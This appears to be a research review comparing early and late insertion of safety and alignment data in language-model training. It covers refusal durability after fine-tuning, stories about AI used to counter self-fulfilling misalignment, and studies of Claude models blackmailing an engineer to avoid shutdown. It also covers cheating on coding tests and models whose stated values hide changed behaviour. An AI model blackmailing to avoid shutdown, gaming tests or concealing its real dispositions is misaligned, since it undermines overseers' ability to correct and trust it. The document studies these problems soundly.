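The three models that saw safety data all finished pretraining on the same mixture, so the most recent text can't explain the differences between them. The model that first saw safety data 60 percent of the way through pretraining did well despite seeing less than half as much of it. A developer may therefore be able to delay safety data through much of pretraining without losing protection, at least when the earlier text is safe.

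Minder and colleagues varied when models were given safety data but kept the amount the same. They pretrained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Another model had written short first-person comments on about 10 percent of the documents, judging their content by a written set of values called a constitution. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and a second only in midtraining. Overall, both learned from exactly the same text and then received the same post-training.

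Starting early worked better for values. On difficult questions about the constitution, the early model scored 14 percentage points higher than the late one, and in moral dilemmas it chose the risky option 19 points less often. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gaps were only 7 and 4 points. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), starting late worked as well as starting early, or slightly better.

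The value results need some caution because Minder and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each option, not what it wrote when answering freely. The early model's advantage in the dilemmas also mostly disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the comments.

They then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on the value tests, but the models given safety data early still did better than the others. Every model also became much less resistant to jailbreaks. On one set of plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and introducing safety data early gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2 percent, so for refusals, a small amount of safety data during later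 training helped more than an early start.

After math fine-tuning, by contrast, the start time clearly affected how often models complied with harmful requests. The type of safety data might explain the difference. Sam and colleagues put refusals directly into pretraining, while the comments mostly expressed values, with refusals left to post-training.

### Durable safety without an early start

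Safety training can also have a lasting effect when it begins after pretraining. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took finished pretrained models and trained them on about 200 million tokens of reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests. They then fine-tuned the models on general examples with no safety data. For Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 7.6 percent afterward, compared with 13.6 percent for a version that had skipped the extra stage. The result was similar with reinforcement learning, where leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered safety by 1.4 points in the version with the extra stage and by 13.2 points in the other.

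The same researchers used one set of reasoning examples in two ways. The attack success rate was 22.8 percent when they used the examples for fine-tuning and 7.5 percent when they used them for midtraining. Both versions started from the same finished model, so the examples arrived at the same point in its training. The versions differed in how the model trained on the examples. In midtraining, for example, it learned to predict every token, including the user's request. The lower rate therefore isn't evidence that safety data should come earlier.

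Shang and colleagues transferred durable safety from one model to another. The "student" was SmolLM2, which had gone through standard pretraining, and the "teacher" was SafeLM. The student wrote answers to safety prompts, and training reduced

$$\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)$$

where $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token at position $l$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The student therefore got guidance on the mistakes it was actually making. After later fine-tuning, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, against 11.6 for a model that had received only ordinary safety post-training. It also kept much more general ability than its teacher, averaging 48 percent on the general tests against 27 percent. Someone still had to pretrain the teacher with safety data, but the student gained much of the benefit after its own pretraining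 was over.

### Models that look alike until the next round of training

In their own experiments, Feng and colleagues studied durability using harmless topics. They pretrained a model on web text, trained it on a smaller data set that teaches a target skill, and then trained it on something unrelated to see how much of the skill survived.

In the main example, the target was text about music. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, varying how much of the music data they included from none to all of it. They then trained every model on music until its loss stopped improving, and finally on chemistry.

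After the second stage, the models were almost equally good at predicting music text, so a developer who tested them only then would have had no reason to prefer one over another. But the more music text a model was pretrained on, the less it forgot during the chemistry training.

These models differed in how much music they had seen overall, the same confound as in the start-time experiment. So Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which each model saw every music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more examples into pretraining made the model worse at music after the second stage but better after the third. This is good evidence that timing itself affects durability. A developer who cares about performance at both points would split the data between pretraining and the second stage.

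In models with a billion weights, early exposure again helped with music. With a newer collection of instruction data, it also improved the balance between keeping the skill and learning the next task, but with an older collection it did not noticeably improve it.

OLMo-2-7B, a public model with seven billion weights, also shows a hint of the effect. After instruction tuning, researchers trained it on chemistry and compared how much it forgot of instruction examples it had previously predicted equally well. It forgot examples that were unfamiliar after pretraining about four times as much as those that were already familiar. Nobody controlled what the model saw in pretraining, so the familiar examples may also differ from the others in other ways.

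To explain the effect, Feng and colleagues used a two-layer linear network, much like the ones Springer and colleagues used to study overtraining. Suppose that music needs some feature of strength $\beta$ that web text and chemistry never use. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is music, the feature has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. The network learns strong features first, so it picks this one up only if

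$$\alpha\beta>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. In an invented example with $\beta=2$ and $\tau=0.01$, a mixture with 1 percent music gives 0.02, which is enough. With no music, the effective strength is zero and the feature never forms.

In this simplified network, a feature that is absent after pretraining stays absent. A model first trained on music in the second stage can therefore learn it only by changing features also used for other subjects, and later chemistry training overwrites those changes. A separate music feature formed during pretraining survives because chemistry text never activates it, just as a backdoor can survive safety training that lacks its trigger. Real networks rarely have features of exactly zero strength, so they can probably also form separate features late, though less readily.

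Early exposure can also help without a third stage. In earlier experiments cited by Feng and colleagues, models with a billion weights were pretrained on 200 billion tokens, a few percent of which came from a repeated set of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After fine-tuning on the same set, they predicted the subject better and had forgotten less general knowledge than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. They matched the best results of those models with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, the early model beat a fine-tuned model three times its size. If people use the model heavily, a smaller one that learned a special subject early may cost less overall than a large ready-made one fine-tuned on that subject.

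In those experiments, however, when the special data set had only 30 million tokens, introducing it in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than introducing it at the beginning. Starting earlier meant repeating the data so often that the model began to memorize it.

### If the early data are unwanted

The explanation for why early exposure helps also applies to material nobody wants the model to learn, so the effects of unwanted data seen early may last longer too. If a model sees a lot of flattery in pretraining and reinforcement learning later strengthens the habit, the flattery might survive unrelated training better than if the model had first seen it in reinforcement learning. This is only an inference, since none of these studies introduced an unwanted behavior at different times and measured how well it lasted. When Souly and colleagues varied the order of poisoned examples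 within fine-tuning, the effects of early ones lasted better in some cases and mostly wore off in others.

A behavior that lasts through unrelated training also isn't necessarily hard to remove. In the linear network, training leaves a separate feature unchanged only if the data don't activate it. Examples that correct flattery would activate a flattery feature, so training on them could weaken it, perhaps with little damage to other abilities because the feature is less entangled with them. Early exposure could then make a behavior more likely to survive unrelated training while lowering its removal cost $C(t)$.

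Good behavior that a model first learns in post-training is in the same position as music first introduced in the second stage, so later training could erase this correction and leave the older habit in place. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity leads to a similar prediction through different reasoning.

An experimenter could test this by adapting the version with a fixed amount of music data, dividing the same unwanted examples between pretraining and post-training in different proportions. They would measure how hard the behavior is to remove from each model, then train the corrected models on an unrelated subject to see how often the behavior returns.

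## Stories about AI inserted early or late, and tested after reinforcement learning

Most safety data teach a model how to handle harmful requests. Pretraining text may also teach it how AI systems usually behave, and the model may then behave that way when a prompt says it is an AI. Much of what people have written about AI is science fiction about machines turning on humans, or technical writing about how AI systems might deceive their developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model trained on many such accounts learns to behave this way itself. If it is right, the unwanted tendency forms long before post-training, and a developer could counter it early, with stories about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, or late, with a few such stories at the end of pretraining.

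### The same documents at three points

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared these options in models with 6.9 billion weights. They used other models to write millions of articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI faces a temptation. The AI behaves well in one set and misbehaves in the other.

Some models trained on one of these sets throughout, with 5.5 billion tokens making up about 1 percent of their text. Others got 500 million tokens during midtraining only, the last 9 percent of training. A third group got 500 million tokens in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. (The paper calls this stage the final 1 percent of training, but it is closer to 0.2 percent.)

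The main test had 2,671 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team had written the documents around these same questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. Post-training was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO, with no RL.

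| Documents added | When | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AI | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |

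(In every case, the prompt told the model that it was an AI.)

Before post-training, the documents inserted last had the largest effect in both directions. Timing may not be the only reason. In the extra stage, half of the text was about AI behavior, compared with 1 percent in the other two schedules, and the team had also raised the learning rate again.

Post-training then undid more of the gains from adding the stories late than from adding them early. Misaligned choices rose by about 3 points in the model that had trained on good stories throughout, and by about 14 in the other two. Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with four system prompts, and with pretraining data with most discussion of AI removed. Starting early gave the lowest rate of misaligned choices in seven of the eight comparisons, though in two of those the next-lowest rate was at most 0.2 points higher.

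Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with music: early exposure helped less at first, but the benefit lasted longer. But they kept the amount of music fixed, while Tice and colleagues' early model trained on 11 times as much text about well-behaved AI as the late ones. A commenter on the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that the lasting effect came more from what the documents contained than from when the model saw them. The result from the extra stage supports this guess, since that model finished only 2 points behind the early one with a fraction of the text.

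The model that trained on stories of misbehaving AI throughout saw by far the most of them, yet after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no added documents. If longer exposure entrenched the tendency, this model should have been the hardest to correct. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behavior early may make it easier for post-training to target. But the model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still getting the same share of bad stories, and they couldn't explain why. They trained each model only once, so this may be chance.

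They also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels and did not drift back toward the pretrained rates. This counts against Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity. But stories about AI behaving well gave no clear protection against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models tested became broadly misaligned.

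### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on math, code and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

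On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good stories did best of the three and the one trained on bad stories did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from a textbook that the documents didn't cover.

The researchers then gave the models seven chat tests, including tests of deception, blackmail and the removal of safety checks. The good-story and bad-story models scored about the same on five of them. The good-story model did better on blackmail, and the bad-story model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on every test. In agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The good-story model did best on two of these evaluations and worst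 on another.

OpenAI has no firm explanation for why bad stories sometimes led to better behavior. One hypothesis is that reading anything about alignment failures makes them more salient to the model, which helps it learn good conduct from RL. This would also fit the low final rate of the model that Tice and colleagues trained on bad stories throughout. Another possibility is that both sets of documents made the models better at recognizing tests.

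### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On the questions they share, both found that the documents still had an effect after post-training. OpenAI concludes that such effects tend to disappear with reasoning training, but in its own results on these questions, the three models still rank in the expected order. The tendency therefore persisted through RL, at least in situations much like those in the documents.

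Most of the disagreement comes from tests that Tice and colleagues didn't run. Their textbook questions had no matching documents, but they used the same two-option format as the questions that did, and covered similar dilemmas. A model can learn that the AI in such a dilemma picks the honest option and still be just as likely to cheat on a coding task. The benefit was already weaker on the textbook questions, so it may be absent in agent tasks because the model learned the lesson narrowly, not because RL erased it.

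The amount and kind of post-training differed too. Tice and colleagues used conversations and preference pairs that included many safety examples, mostly about harmful requests and not power-seeking or deception. OpenAI used RL that rewarded correct solutions. During this RL, behavior improved on every chat test except blackmail, and the improvement was larger than the differences in behavior between the sets of stories. Those differences might have been easier to see if RL had left behavior unchanged.

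OpenAI also inserted its documents at only one point, between pretraining and post-training. This is most like Tice and colleagues' extra stage, which changed the pretrained model a great deal but lost much of its benefit in post-training. OpenAI's researchers say that the effects might last better through RL if the documents were inserted earlier. Neither study tested this, because Tice and colleagues did not use RL and OpenAI did not insert documents early.

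### Documents that do carry over to agent tasks

Two months later, Anthropic reported a much better result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examined why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in agent tasks the models relied on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, though nobody traced the behavior to particular stories.

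Anthropic trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI. With a large, well-made set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL. But that RL targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the same kind of conduct the documents described, whereas OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct solutions. Anthropic's result shows that late documents and RL can reinforce each other, but not that the documents' effect would last through RL that rewards something else.

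*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. Its models assigned crews to trading ships and could either follow a charter for sharing work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. One model, with about 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 example assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later disagreed, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That figure fell to 13 percent when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew.

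This is close to a measurement of removal, because a small number of relevant examples overrode a motive the model had learned from a huge amount of text. A motive learned from stories about bad AI might be just as easy to override, provided the developer knows which situations the examples need to cover. In the reverse test, a model trained to maximize profit chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. The model that had switched to the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

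RL weakened the effect of the documents even without conflicting examples. In another model, training on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points when RL came next. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

Midtraining documents seem to help most when the later examples agree with them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models first on documents explaining how they should behave and why, then on example conversations. This cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions in agent tasks from 68 to 5 percent. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without midtraining, left the rate at 48 percent. On a second model, with up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning on written reasoning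 alone caught up, so the advantage of midtraining may not last through heavy reasoning training.

Midtraining can also prepare a model for bad examples that a developer can't remove. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 120 billion weights that unsafe behavior belongs in contexts with a special marker, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that marker present. Tested without the marker, the model had an average rate of broad misalignment of 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for a model that hadn't gone through this midtraining. The method did not work reliably in a smaller model or a larger one. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well, which suggests that starting before post-training added little for this purpose.

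### A character trained from the first token

Minder and colleagues compared early and late value comments using a method called Synthetic Persona Pretraining. The model trains on these comments, called reflections, rather than on stories about other AIs. The reflections are in the first person and follow the same marker that later introduces the assistant's answers. Post-training then uses answers in the same voice to connect the assistant with the character the model has already learned, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

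The researchers tested whether something learned only in pretraining could carry over to the finished assistant. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, one article at a time. The model trained on reflections from the start still cited the missing article, on average 21 percent as often as it did when no examples were removed. A model trained without the reflections never cited it.

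The values also lasted better than the refusals. When the researchers disabled the internal direction that produces refusals, every model became easy to jailbreak, but the early models still scored higher on questions about values. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent barely changed the value scores. Pretraining therefore seems to have determined the models' values, while their refusals depended mostly on later training.

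Because the early and late models learned from the same reflections, this study is better evidence about timing than Tice and colleagues' comparison. But its post-training used only 300,000 single-turn conversations and no RL, so it can't show whether a character learned early would persist through the kind of training OpenAI used.

Writing in the first person may matter as much as the timing. Smaller models trained on third-person reflections scored close to an ordinary model on the constitution test. Tice and colleagues' stories also describe AI from the outside, which might be one reason they had so little effect on OpenAI's model in agent tasks. Anthropic's success with fiction suggests that stories can work, though many of Anthropic's stories described the AI's inner reasoning in detail.

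### The case for committing early

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that models should learn values from the start of training. They consider current practice superficial because developers add values only after the model has formed its patterns of reasoning, when it may be too late for deep alignment. They propose rewriting the training data as one individual's experiences, told in the first person, ordering it from simple to complex, and including values "from training token 1 onward". They argue that this would make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

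This would create entanglement on purpose. If a model's abilities depend on the same features as its values, an attacker can't easily remove the values without damaging the abilities. But a developer who chose the wrong values, or described them badly, would have the same difficulty. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, that the model would adapt less easily to different products, and that rewriting so much text would take a lot of work, most of which they expect existing models to do.

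Their article contains no experiments, but three of its authors later worked on Synthetic Persona Pretraining. That team argues that pretraining covers far more situations than post-training can, giving the model more chances to learn how its values apply. They conclude that deep values are difficult to add after pretraining. The strongest evidence they offer is that the early models' lead on the harder value tests grew with model size and the amount of pretraining.

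### The case for intervening late

Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since moved away from full pretraining runs. It says midtraining "can do the job" and lets Geodesic work with larger, more capable open models. AI companies also told Geodesic that a change to midtraining is easier to adopt than one that requires training a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers likewise chose midtraining because it is easier to try out safely.

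A late stage also takes much less training to repeat. In Tice and colleagues' setup, redoing the extra stage and supervised fine-tuning takes about 5 billion tokens, while starting again takes more than 550 billion. A developer who finds a mistake in the documents could therefore correct it without repeating pretraining. The late version also lost slightly less general ability, averaging 47 percent on seven tests, compared with 45 percent for the early version and 49 percent for the model with no added documents.

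Later corrections can work too. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Its average rate of misbehavior in three agent scenarios fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Ten times as many tokens of examples that closely resembled the test scenarios, but contained less careful reasoning, lowered it only to 15 percent. In another of its experiments, OpenAI added a small share of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary RL mixture and found broad improvements in alignment. The quality of a late correction may therefore matter more than how long the model trained beforehand.

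Even so, Geodesic Research does not think developers can leave everything to the end. It expects long RL on difficult tasks to be the main source of misalignment, and says bad habits learned there may be hard to remove, especially if a more advanced model can protect them. It therefore wants good values in place before RL begins, which midtraining allows. Its claim about removal is a forecast. In Beigi and colleagues' coding model, correcting the reward quickly suppressed the cheating but did not remove it.
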